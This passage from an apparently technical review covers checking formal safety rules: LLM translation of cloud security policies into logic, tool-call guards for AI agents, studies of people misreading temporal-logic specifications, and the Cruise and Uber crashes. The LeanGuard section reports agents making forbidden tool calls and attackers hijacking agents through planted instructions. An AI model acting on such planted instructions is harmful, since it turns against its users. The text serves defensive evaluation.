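Chakraborty and colleagues did not test whether the hazard list was complete. Two teams working independently can estimate how many hazards such a list omits. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the teams overlook different hazards.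 Teams with the same training and system model will tend to overlook the same ones, and the true number missing will then be higher than the estimate.

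## Cloud security policies: one sentence, several formulas

FRET avoids ambiguous wording by having engineers rewrite each requirement in restricted English. Cloud providers publish thousands of security rules in ordinary English and keep changing them, so Acar and Goldweber of Amazon Web Services (AWS) consider automatic translation the only practical option. The rules they translate apply to templates, files that describe the servers, storage and permissions an engineer wants to set up. A program checks each template before deployment, so there is no trace and the formulas need no "always" or "until". A formula that is too weak still lets something dangerous pass, as it would in a monitor.

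Their main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." Suppose a language model proposes four formulas for it:

- Certificate and token: on every request, client and server show each other certificates (a protocol called mutual TLS), and the request carries a signed token that authorises payments.
- Certificate and address: the same exchange of certificates, and the request comes from an approved network address.
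- Certificate: the exchange of certificates alone.
- Any credential: every request carries a valid key, token or certificate.

Majority voting has the model translate the sentence several times and keeps the most common formula. This formula reflects the model's usual interpretation, which may be wrong because the correct interpretation depends on where the service runs and which regulations apply to it.

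### Ordering the candidates

Acar and Goldweber instead arrange the candidates by strictness. For each pair, a logic solver checks whether one formula entails the other, meaning every configuration that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. "Certificate and token" entails "certificate", which entails "any credential" because a certificate is a credential. Neither of the two strictest formulas entails the other, because a request can carry a token without coming from an approved address.

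The result is an entailment graph, with an arrow from each formula to every weaker one. Formulas that entail each other count as one. The method adds "false" as the strictest formula and "true" as the weakest. The ordering doesn't use the language model, and the graph stays the same wherever the service runs.

### One search, step by step

A company enforcing the rule wants the weakest sufficient candidate. The downward search starts at "false", which is always sufficient, and moves to weaker formulas as long as they remain sufficient.

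At each step, a language model has to judge only the configurations that the weaker formula *v* allows and the stricter formula *u* does not. The formula "*v* and not *u*" describes these configurations. Given the original sentence and a description of the context, the model looks for a newly allowed configuration that breaks the rule. The other configurations that satisfy *v* also satisfy *u*, which has already passed, so they need no further check.

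Suppose the payment service runs in a trusted internal network with no compliance requirements. A longer version of the example adds a fifth formula, "arriving requests", under which every request that actually reaches the service carries a valid credential. Starting with the token, the search goes as follows:

| Next formula | What it would newly admit | Does this meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate and token | Services that require both | Yes |
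| Certificate | Clients with a certificate but no token | Yes |
| Any credential | Clients with a key but no certificate | Yes |
| Arriving requests | A service with no credential checks and, so far, no requests | No |

The search ends at "any credential". The branch that starts with "certificate and address" also ends there, because approved addresses are unnecessary in a trusted network.

For a service that handles card payments on an open network, the same graph leads to a different result. The payment card industry's security standard requires proof of payment-specific authorisation, so the model keeps the token and the search stops at "certificate and token". "Certificate and address" is ruled out because no list of addresses covers all the legitimate clients.

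### Ambiguity as a formula

The upward search looks for the strongest necessary formula, which is what a customer of the payment service can safely assume. It starts at "true" and moves to stricter formulas as long as the rule guarantees what they add. In the internal network, it stops at "arriving requests". The next formula, "any credential", would require checks even on a service that receives no requests, and neither the sentence nor the context settles whether the rule requires that.

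The two searches therefore end at different formulas, and the gap between them is what the sentence leaves open. Acar and Goldweber write the gap as a formula of its own:

strongest necessary formula, and not the weakest sufficient one, and the context.

In the example, this describes a service that doesn't enforce credentials, although every request so far has carried one. The clearest case is a new service not yet connected to the network. It satisfies "arriving requests" because no requests have arrived, but once connected, it would accept its first request without any check. An engineer can see from the formula that the question for the rule's author is whether the checks have to be in place before any request arrives.

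If no configuration satisfies the gap formula, the context determines the meaning. Adding candidates or facts about the context can shrink the gap but never widen it. A solver can't always determine whether the gap is empty, because part of the context usually remains in English. In the 20 test cases described below, the solver found the gap empty in 13 and could not decide the other seven.

A third context, in which a regulator requires at least two independent layers of authentication, shows how much the search results depend on the model's answers. The downward search returns both of the strictest formulas, and the upward search returns "certificate". The gap between these results includes a service where all clients show certificates, half of them add a token and the other half use approved addresses. Every request then has two layers, but neither strict formula is true of all requests.

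The upward result is questionable, though. The model's derivation of "certificate" requires that two layers of authentication include an exchange of certificates, but a key together with an approved address would also make two layers. If that combination is allowed, a customer who relies on certificates is assuming too much. This doubtful step occurs in Acar and Goldweber's own example.

### The theorem and its condition

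Acar and Goldweber prove that if the model never accepts a false step, every formula that the downward search returns is sufficient and every formula that the upward search returns is necessary. The proof for the downward search starts from "false", which is sufficient, and uses the fact that each correctly accepted step leads from one sufficient formula to another. They checked the proofs by machine in Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs.

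The theorem holds for any set of candidates. If they are all poor, the search may return a formula that is much too strict, or only "false", which a tool should report as a failure to find an answer. Majority voting lacks this protection and returns a bad formula when all the candidates are bad.

The model may also reject true steps. The search then stops too early, at a formula that is stricter than necessary, which causes false alarms but no misses. Accepting a false step is much worse, because the search then reaches an insufficient formula. Every formula below it is weaker still, so no later answer on that path can correct the error. Even when all the answers are right, the guarantee depends on reading the sentence and its context correctly, and no proof can establish that a formula captures the meaning of an English sentence.

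### Twenty cases judged by an expert

The evaluation used 64 existing rules for 20 kinds of AWS resource. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote ten formulas for each rule and also judged the steps of the search. It answered each question five times, and the search continued only if a majority of the answers were yes. For 44 of the rules, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, the researchers deployed templates that obeyed the rule and templates that broke it, and an expert then judged the formula each method chose.

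One comparison method was majority voting. In another, universal self-consistency, a language model reads all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the rest. The third kept the same model but removed the graph, and the model judged whether each candidate as a whole was sufficient rather than judging single steps.

| Method | Same as the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No formula |
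|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same model, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Majority voting was unsafe in 25% of the cases and self-consistency in 10%. The graph produced no unsafe choices in 20 cases, but its true unsafe rate could still be as high as 14% (95% confidence), and the two-case difference from self-consistency could easily be chance. The difference in exact matches, 18 against 10, is more convincing.

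Voting gives the wrong result for one of the rules, which requires all methods (the operations a web interface offers) to have logging switched on. Four of the ten candidates meant "if there are any methods, they all log", and three meant "there is at least one method, and all of them log". The first reading won, but it accepts a configuration without any methods, which AWS treats as a violation. Semantic entropy, a standard measure of disagreement, is 1.846 bits for these ten candidates, which shows that they differ but not how. The gap formula is "there are no methods", which is the case where the two readings disagree.

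Without the graph, the model was also inconsistent on three of the 20 rules, accepting a weak formula but rejecting a stricter one that entails it. Acar and Goldweber conclude that the safety comes from the graph and not merely from access to a model that can judge entailment.

However, the theorem doesn't quite cover the procedure that produced the 18 matches. In the version it covers, the search starts at "false" and first checks whether the strictest real candidate is sufficient. The program in the experiment skips this check and assumes that the candidate is sufficient. The model without a graph did have to judge the strictest candidate, and in six cases it rejected every candidate, including that one, although the expert's formula was among them. With the check restored, the search would probably have returned nothing in those six cases, though it would still have been safe.

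For the 44 rules with equivalent candidates, the graph has only one formula, so the program has no steps to check and returns that formula without querying the model. If all ten translations misread a rule in the same way, the result is wrong. The expert's scores don't include these rules, so they don't measure how often this happens.

### Three false steps and ten missing questions

For a larger test, the researchers added two altered versions of each rule and obtained 152 statements whose candidate formulas disagreed. This time, the statements came with no description of the context. A language model reviewed the formulas that the graph method chose, and the researchers inspected the 13 it flagged.

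Three of the 13 were unsafe because the model had accepted a false step. Two of these concerned the same rule, which requires a setting for encrypted data transfer to be "ENABLED". The chosen formula also allowed "enabled", which AWS doesn't recognise, so the template would deploy without encryption. The third concerned a rule with the remark "Node.js and Python only", which names two environments for running code. The model treated the rule as not applying to other environments, so the formula allowed a Java configuration that AWS can't deploy.

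The theorem's condition failed in all three cases, so these errors don't contradict the theorem. They show that a real model fails to meet the condition even on short, technical sentences. The researchers expect that giving the model AWS's lists of permitted values would have prevented the errors, but they haven't tested this.

In the other ten flagged cases, none of the candidates was sufficient. The search should have reported no answer, but it skips the first question and so returned a formula that was too weak. Acar and Goldweber count these cases as abstentions and report 149 safe results out of 152 (98.0%). They also report 139 (91.4%), based on the formulas that the program actually returned. The second figure is the relevant one for anyone who would install the output without reading it. The obvious fix is to ask the first question, but judging by the six rejections in the smaller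 test, this would also make the tool return no formula for some rules when it has a good one.

Three is also a minimum, because the model that reviewed the formulas had also judged the steps and may share the misreadings in those steps. Nobody inspected the 139 formulas it didn't flag.

The researchers also measured the condition directly by treating the expert's formula as the true meaning in the 20 expert-judged cases and having a solver recheck the 30 steps the model had accepted. Seven steps depended on facts stated only in English. Of the other 23, 22 were true and one was false, an error rate of about 4%, but with so few steps the true rate could be from 0.1% to 22%.

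Joining all the candidates with "and" would also score well on safety, because the resulting formula is at least as strict as each of them. In the larger test, this combined formula was never weaker than what the graph search had certified. Majority voting chose a weaker formula for 24% of the statements, and self-consistency did so for 22%. The main evidence that the graph search also avoids needlessly strict formulas is the 18 matches in the smaller test.

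### Translating there and back

A round-trip check translates a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and compares the result with the original. The check can also start from a formula, translate it into English, and translate the English back into a formula. A solver can then prove whether the two formulas are equivalent, which is more reliable than comparing two English texts.

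The check can detect details lost in translation but can miss an ambiguity. Suppose a model translates the logging rule into "if there are any methods, they all log". Another model might translate this back into English as "all methods must have logging enabled", which is almost word for word the original. If a third translation then produces the same formula, the round trip succeeds even though the formula is too weak. A person still has to confirm the meaning of at least one of the two versions.

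*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of round-trip generation for access policies. Models without extended reasoning produced policies equivalent to the reference in 45.8% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 93.7%. The test relied on having a correct policy to compare against, which a company writing a new policy doesn't have.

### From policy documents to enforced rules

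Amazon offers its customers automatic translation of policies into logic through a service called Automated Reasoning checks. According to *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026), the checks implement a method published by Bayless and colleagues in 2025. Language models turn a policy document into logical rules, each paired with a plain-language version. Once an AI system's answer has also been translated into logic, a solver can prove that it agrees with the rules or contradicts them. The proof doesn't show that the document or the answer was translated correctly. A reviewer has to compare the rules with the document, and the plain-language versions help only as far as they match the logical rules.

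Akinfaderin and Subramanian instead put the rules into the instructions of an agent that answers questions about company finances. This raised the share of factually correct answers by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. It doesn't guarantee anything about an individual answer, because the agent can still ignore a rule.

Other tools control what someone is allowed to do. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate the instructions given to agents into policy-as-code, rules that a program can enforce. Acar and Goldweber place this work among methods that check or repair one translation at a time instead of comparing several. A verifier can prove only what somebody has stated formally, so these methods need a trustworthy target to check the translation against.

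AutoCedar builds such a target before it writes the policy. It writes policies in Cedar, a language for access rules that denies every request unless a rule permits it. In the main example, a musician shares an album, and band members and the producer may download tracks that are not under embargo. A language model turns each source sentence into a small piece of Cedar code, and a reviewer approves each piece beside its sentence. The tool uses the approved pieces to calculate floors, which are requests the final policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. The model then writes the policy and repairs it until a solver proves that it satisfies every floor and ceiling for every request the vocabulary can express.

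The proof depends on the approved pieces being correct. If "band member" is translated as a role that any user can hold, a member of any other band could download the album, and no later check would reveal this, because every check uses the same vocabulary. The checks also cover only the actions that the document mentions, so a final policy with an extra rule that let fans delete tracks would still pass. The reviewer may also be another language model, in which case no person has confirmed the meaning.

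AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference policy in 89% of 200 cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. Vatsa and colleagues also tested 316 requests based on documents from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 of those correctly. Of AutoCedar's 48 failures, 46 were requests that its vocabulary could not express.

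LeanGuard checks an agent's tool calls while the agent runs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (*LEANGUARD*, 2026) write its rules in Lean, using temporal operators such as "once" and "since" that refer to earlier events. They prove that every call the program allows satisfies the temporal-logic meaning of the rules. If evidence is missing, the program denies the call. It also accepts each user confirmation only once and ties it to one exact action, which supplies the link between approval and action that Kekatos and colleagues found missing from recorded runs.

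A language model drafted the rules from the policy documents of τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and people corrected them. The final version has 45 rules. The proof starts from these rules, so it can't reveal an instruction that the translation left out. It also assumes that the evidence about accounts and orders is accurate.

Without LeanGuard, agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and with it they made none. A language model that judged the same tasks against the original documents found violations in 9.7% of runs without a guard and in 6.5% when LeanGuard explained its denials to the agent. Some of the remaining violations may be the judge's mistakes. Others may break instructions outside the 45 rules, which cover only the part of each document that can be enforced on tool calls.

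Enforcement lowered the success rate on these tasks only from 72.7% to 70.9%, which is not a significant difference. In a second test, attackers tried to take over the agent through planted instructions. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents were allowed to read data but not change it.

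*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the work. In one variant of the tool, a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, a program that checks the policy, and a proof that the program accepts exactly what the specification allows. People then need to review only the specification. The proof doesn't cover how the program gets its facts. Sometimes a language model has to extract them from the agent's reasoning, and if it extracts them incorrectly, a correct program can give a wrong verdict.

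Some policies, such as "be polite to upset customers", are too vague for a solver to check. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) breaks such policies into narrow questions for small language models and combines the answers with ordinary code. It gives up formal guarantees and instead tests the resulting program on examples labelled by a stronger model, adding new ones where the program is likely to be wrong. The program is therefore judged against the stronger model's interpretation of the policy, even where that interpretation is mistaken.

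*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) combines model answers with logical rules to review contracts, and tests each rule on a passage that should trigger it. This test catches rules that never fire, but not rules that fire on harmless clauses.

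## People asked to check formal properties

Several of the methods described so far leave the last step to a human reader. Nesterini and colleagues keep their driving formulas short so that people can inspect them. In AutoCedar, a reviewer approves each piece of code alongside the sentence it came from. Both assume that a person who reads a formula can tell what it permits.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence that people can read formal specifications. They searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with words such as "interpretable", and found 25 that made that claim. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support. None had asked anyone other than its authors to interpret the formulas.

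### Will the blue team always win?

The researchers then ran such a test themselves. They asked 62 adults, most of them without training in formal logic, to judge rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. For each question, participants saw a starting position and an STL rule that restricts the blue team's plans. They chose one of three answers:

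- Valid: every plan that obeys the rule wins.
- Invalid, no plan: no plan can obey the rule.
- Invalid, loss possible: some plan obeys the rule and loses.

A valid rule is therefore a sufficient formula for winning, with the extra condition that at least one plan satisfies it.

In an invented example, the flag is six squares east of the blue player, and a red player stands halfway between them. The rule is "reach the flag within 20 steps and be home within 40". A plan that walks around the red player obeys the rule and wins, but a plan that goes straight through the red player's square also obeys the rule and loses. The correct answer is therefore "loss possible", but anyone who considers only the first plan will answer "valid".

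Participants saw the rules in three formats: the raw formula, English text with each condition on its own line and nested parts indented, and a decision tree, which some mining methods produce. After a tutorial with practice questions and feedback, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60 and rated their confidence in each answer.

### Too ready to approve

Participants judged 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random choice among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, higher than the average participant, despite approving every rule that allowed a loss.

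More often than not, people were right about valid rules but wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

Approving a bad safety rule is more dangerous than rejecting a good one. If a reviewer rejects a good rule, somebody has to look at it again, but if the reviewer approves a bad one, the monitor stays silent during the failure and everyone else has a reason to trust it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 candidate rules permit a crash, and that a reviewer approves 70% of the good rules and 60% of the bad ones. The approved set then contains 56 good rules and 12 bad ones. The review has discarded 24 good rules and only reduced the share that permits a crash from 20% to about 18%.

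The share of wrong answers in the experiment overstates the share of unsafe approvals, because a participant who wrongly answered "no plan" about a losing rule had still rejected it.

Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so reviewers' doubts would not help find the mistakes either. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident in both cases. People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks.

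The format made no significant difference to accuracy, even though participants preferred the English text, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. The complexity of the rule had no significant effect either, although errors tended to be slightly more common on complex rules. All the rules were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols, so this is little evidence about long ones.

### Reading an "always" that isn't there

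Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied smaller tasks, which give a better idea of what goes wrong. They surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had worked with LTL. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula.

One of the formulas was "if the red light is on, it is on three steps later". With no "always" in front, LTL applies this only to the first step. Take the following trace:

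| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | off | on | off | off | off | off |

The trace satisfies the formula because the light is off at step 1, so the "if" part is false and the formula requires nothing more. If the formula began with "always", the trace would violate it, because the light is on at step 2 and off at step 5. Each researcher received three of the five formulas to translate, so about 17 received this one. Four of them translated it as if it began with "always".

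A reviewer who makes this mistake could approve "if there is an obstacle, brake at the next step" as a rule for the whole journey. The monitor would check it only once, as the car sets off.

"Until" causes similar trouble because some people think "p until q" requires p to stop when q begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. Most people would expect the motor to be off after that, but the formula "motor on until at the destination" also holds if the motor keeps running. In both examples, the formula is weaker than the reader believes, so the monitor will miss violations that the reader expects it to catch.

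Writing formulas was harder than reading them. In the survey's second round, students got 47% of their translations into LTL wrong and 23% of their translations into English. The researchers got 28% and 15% wrong. A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, used finite traces, like the ones a monitor records. Researchers from a specialist symposium made mistakes in 34% of the formulas they wrote and 20% of their descriptions, but in only 8% of their verdicts on single traces.

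Judging one trace is thus the easiest of these tasks. The capture-the-flag question is much harder because it concerns every trace that satisfies the rule. But some of the bias remains even when people judge single traces. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 survey and found that its participants also had more trouble recognising traces that violated a formula than traces that satisfied it.

### Making reviewers show their work

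In a second paper, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge rules better if they first have to draw examples. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game, in which a blue player must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. Each person judged ten rules as valid or invalid.

A control group could answer without drawing paths. The other groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rule before they could answer "valid", or one losing path that obeyed it before they could answer "invalid". In one of these groups, a monitor rejected any path that broke the rule.

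| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 min |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 min |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 min |

Guessing would give 50%. The differences between the groups were not significant, so drawing roughly doubled the time without a clear benefit. But the groups were small, with 13 to 15 people each after the researchers excluded those who had given up. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gain from drawing with feedback, calculated from the published figures, is −6 to +16 percentage points. A useful improvement is therefore still possible, but a very large one is unlikely.

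Without feedback, 34% of the paths that people drew broke the rule. But misreading the rule can't explain all the wrong answers, because when a rule was invalid, the people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to find winning paths but overlooked the losing one.

One participant had a better strategy. They imagined that the robot wanted to be caught and asked whether the rule would stop it, as a falsifier does with control software. Hurley and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, automating this by showing reviewers runs that only just satisfy the formula, which are easy to find using STL's robustness values.

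The approval bias did not reappear in this study. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules. One possible reason is that two of the three groups had to draw three paths to approve a rule but only one to reject it. If that was the reason, a review procedure could easily do the same by making approval take more work than rejection.

### Beginners in an invented game

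The participants in these studies were mostly beginners who had a short tutorial and no stake in the outcome. Training clearly helps people read formulas. In the follow-up to the LTL survey, students who had just had a lecture on LTL answered 92% of the original survey's questions correctly. Siu and colleagues also cite work by Vinter on Z, another formal language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. The two game experiments included only 13 and 7 people, respectively, who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, far too few to show how experienced professionals would perform.

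Low effort may also have lowered the first result. Participants received $5 for finishing and 67 cents for each correct answer, with a bonus for the best scores, and the analysis included all 62. In the 2024 study, eight of the 51 people in the three groups gave up, and the researchers left them out of the scores. That study's 65% average is probably a fairer estimate of what a willing beginner can do. A reviewer with that accuracy would still be wrong about one rule in three, which is too often to be a strong safeguard.

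Hurley and colleagues deliberately wrote their rules in grid coordinates, which also made the task harder. If a rule had said "always more than two squares from a red player, and eventually at the goal", most people would have seen at once that it was safe. Engineers who write their own rules can often choose such words, so the experiments are more relevant to mined formulas, whose signals, such as the number of black pixels in a camera image, may be only indirectly related to the danger.

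The game was easier than real work in one respect. It defined winning exactly, so a computer could have checked the rules against that definition. People are needed when nobody has written the goal down, and then they also have to decide what counts as harm. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people can't check a rule against such a simple goal, they will probably do worse with "watch out for nearby cyclists". That is plausible but unproven, since most adults know far more about cyclists than about an invented grid game.

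### Judging runs instead of formulas

If people are best at judging single traces, a tool could show them only traces. PICK, a method by Prasad and colleagues, starts with several candidate formulas from a language model. Like NeuroSTAR, it looks for traces on which the candidates disagree, but a person rather than a language model judges them. PICK uses the person's answers to eliminate candidates.

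One of their examples is "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first". Consider two candidates:

- Red is on now, and from some later point on it stays off.
- Red is off until a step at which it is on and after which it stays off.

If the light is on for the first two steps and then stays off, the first candidate accepts the trace and the second rejects it. Anyone who understands the sentence can see, without reading either formula, that the light was on for one step too many.

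In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 13 classifications to work through nine candidate formulas, and a median of eight for three. The effort is modest, but these numbers don't measure how often people ended up with the right formula. A mistake that all the candidates share can still go unnoticed, as in NeuroSTAR, although PICK reports a problem when the user's answers eliminate every candidate.

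*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) builds candidate specifications from traces that the user has already labelled. In its example, a robot may pick something up and then deliver it, but may not do both in the same step. The tool can limit its questions to physically possible runs. The example uses a simulated teacher, so it can't show how a tired or careless person's answers would affect the result.

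STL Debugger displays example signals for people who write formulas themselves. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that its authors, who have a background in logic, used the tool to correct their drafts. This is encouraging, but it is the users' account of their own work rather than an experiment.

### When a tool works out the answer

The clearest evidence that a tool can help reviewers comes from cloud security. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents PolicySummarizer, which describes the files that an access policy makes available. The tool converts the policy into an automaton and extracts an exact pattern for the permitted file paths. For one short policy, this pattern had more than 4,000 characters. A language model then shortens the pattern, and the tool calculates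 how closely the short version matches the exact one. If the match falls below the user's threshold, the tool returns the exact pattern.

The researchers asked 41 software engineers and graduate students to review policies, first from the raw code and then with the tool's summary. In one task, a policy contained several narrow restrictions and one broad permission that gave access to all the storage. In the other, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same access.

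| Question | Correct from raw code | Correct with summary |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 61% | 100% |
| Name an accessible path outside the intended storage | 71% | 85% |
| Which paths did the change add? | 44% | 95% |
| Which paths did the change remove? | 39% | 93% |

The correct answer to both of the last two questions was "none", so the largest gain, from 39% to 93%, came from fewer false alarms, where people saw changes that weren't there. The first question is more relevant to safety because a wrong answer could leave storage open. The summary eliminated all 16 errors on that question.

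Everyone saw the raw code first, so some of the improvement may come from a second look at the same policy. To allow for this, Vatsa and colleagues treat the second question's gain, which was not significant, entirely as a learning effect that corrects half of the initial errors. The same effect would have raised the score on the hardest question from 39% to about 70%, well below the observed 93%.

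The short pattern summarizing a policy matched the exact one for 497 of 546 AWS policies, within a limit on path length, but had little or no overlap with it for 27. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring an exact match for high-security reviews, which would give reviewers the long version for about 9% of the policies. An unchecked explanation from a language model would be a poor substitute, because reasoning models explained policies consistently but predicted only 59% to 68% of individual access decisions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

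PolicySummarizer's task also differs from judging a temporal rule. The order of events doesn't matter in these policies, and the permitted paths often fit into one short pattern. More importantly, the questions were about what the policy allows, which the tool calculates. A solver could have answered the last two without a human. In the capture-the-flag experiment, participants had to work out what the rule allowed and then decide whether all of it was safe. Even with an equally good summary of the permitted plans, they would still have had to notice the one that runs into a red player.

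## Road accidents in which the rule guarded against the wrong thing

In two well-documented road accidents, a driving system followed a safety rule that dealt with one danger and left people exposed to a worse one. Engineers at Cruise and Uber wrote these rules by hand rather than mining them from data, so the accidents are not direct evidence of how well mining works. They do show that when a rule guards against the wrong danger, people can get hurt even though the rule is clear and the system obeys it.

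### San Francisco: leave the traffic lane

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. Cruise (2024) later published an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, notes that the published version is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The timeline is still detailed enough to show how the rule operated.

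The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented contact, and a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The taxi started braking 0.25 seconds before the impact and struck her at 18.6 mph.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the taxi's software had a rule for responding to a crash based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay in place. The taxi had hit the woman with its front bumper, which called for an emergency stop. But the software located the impact from its latest tracking data, and just before the collision the laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software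 therefore recorded a side impact, for which the response was to stop in the outermost lane.

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, stood still for less than a tenth of a second, and set off again. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet. It had been in the outermost lane all along, but a map error kept the software from accepting that position. A rule about malfunctions finally stopped the car. The left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the software classified this as a fault and triggered an immediate stop.

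In words, the property behind this manoeuvre was "always, after a side collision, the car leaves moving traffic and stops in the outermost lane". It guards against a real danger, a second crash with the stationary car. A property that matched the harm would be "always, after a collision with a person or an unidentified object, the car stays still until somebody has established that nobody is under or touching it". A monitor for this property would have raised an alarm as soon as the taxi moved off, whereas one that checked the original property using the software's own record of a side impact would not have.

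Exponent names the wrong impact location as the root cause of the second movement, but the rule was also at fault. It used the side of the impact as a proxy for whether moving was safe, and a person struck from the side can also end up in front of a wheel. After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Its own categories therefore allowed for an injured person, yet it still pulled over. A driver would not need to know which part of the car had been hit to stop and check. Exponent adds that an attentive driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

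Cruise recalled the software in 950 driving systems and updated the part that detects collisions. The company reported that the taxi would have remained stationary with the update. It did not say whether it had changed the rule, the way the software locates an impact, or both.

### Tempe: do not brake for a false alarm

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with an operator on board killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The official account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian:

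| Time before impact | Speed | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
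| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and restarted its prediction. It also predicted paths from typical goals, so it treated a bicycle in a traffic lane as likely to follow that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their movement and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

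The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the operator. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

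Written as a property, Uber's rule was "always, if avoiding a collision would take emergency braking, delay braking for one second, then brake hard only if that will prevent the collision", and the car complied with it. To guard against the actual harm, the property would have to be "always, if anything the car could injure is in its path or moving towards it, whatever its classification, brake early enough to stop, or as hard as possible if it is too late to stop".

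The missing provision for people crossing probably did more damage than the one-second delay. A rough calculation from the speeds in the table, which does not appear in the NTSB's report, suggests this. The car covered about 22 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. With constant braking at 7 m/s² over that distance, it would have hit the woman at √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 m/s (18 mph). But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With that limit, the impact speed would still have been 30 to 35 mph even without the delay. If the software had predicted a crossing 2.6 seconds before impact, braking that built up to only 5 m/s² would have stopped the car in time.

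The human operator was supposed to cover these gaps. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her distraction by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking because of possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

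Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as the system permits even when braking will only soften a collision. It also made Volvo's systems available during automated driving. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

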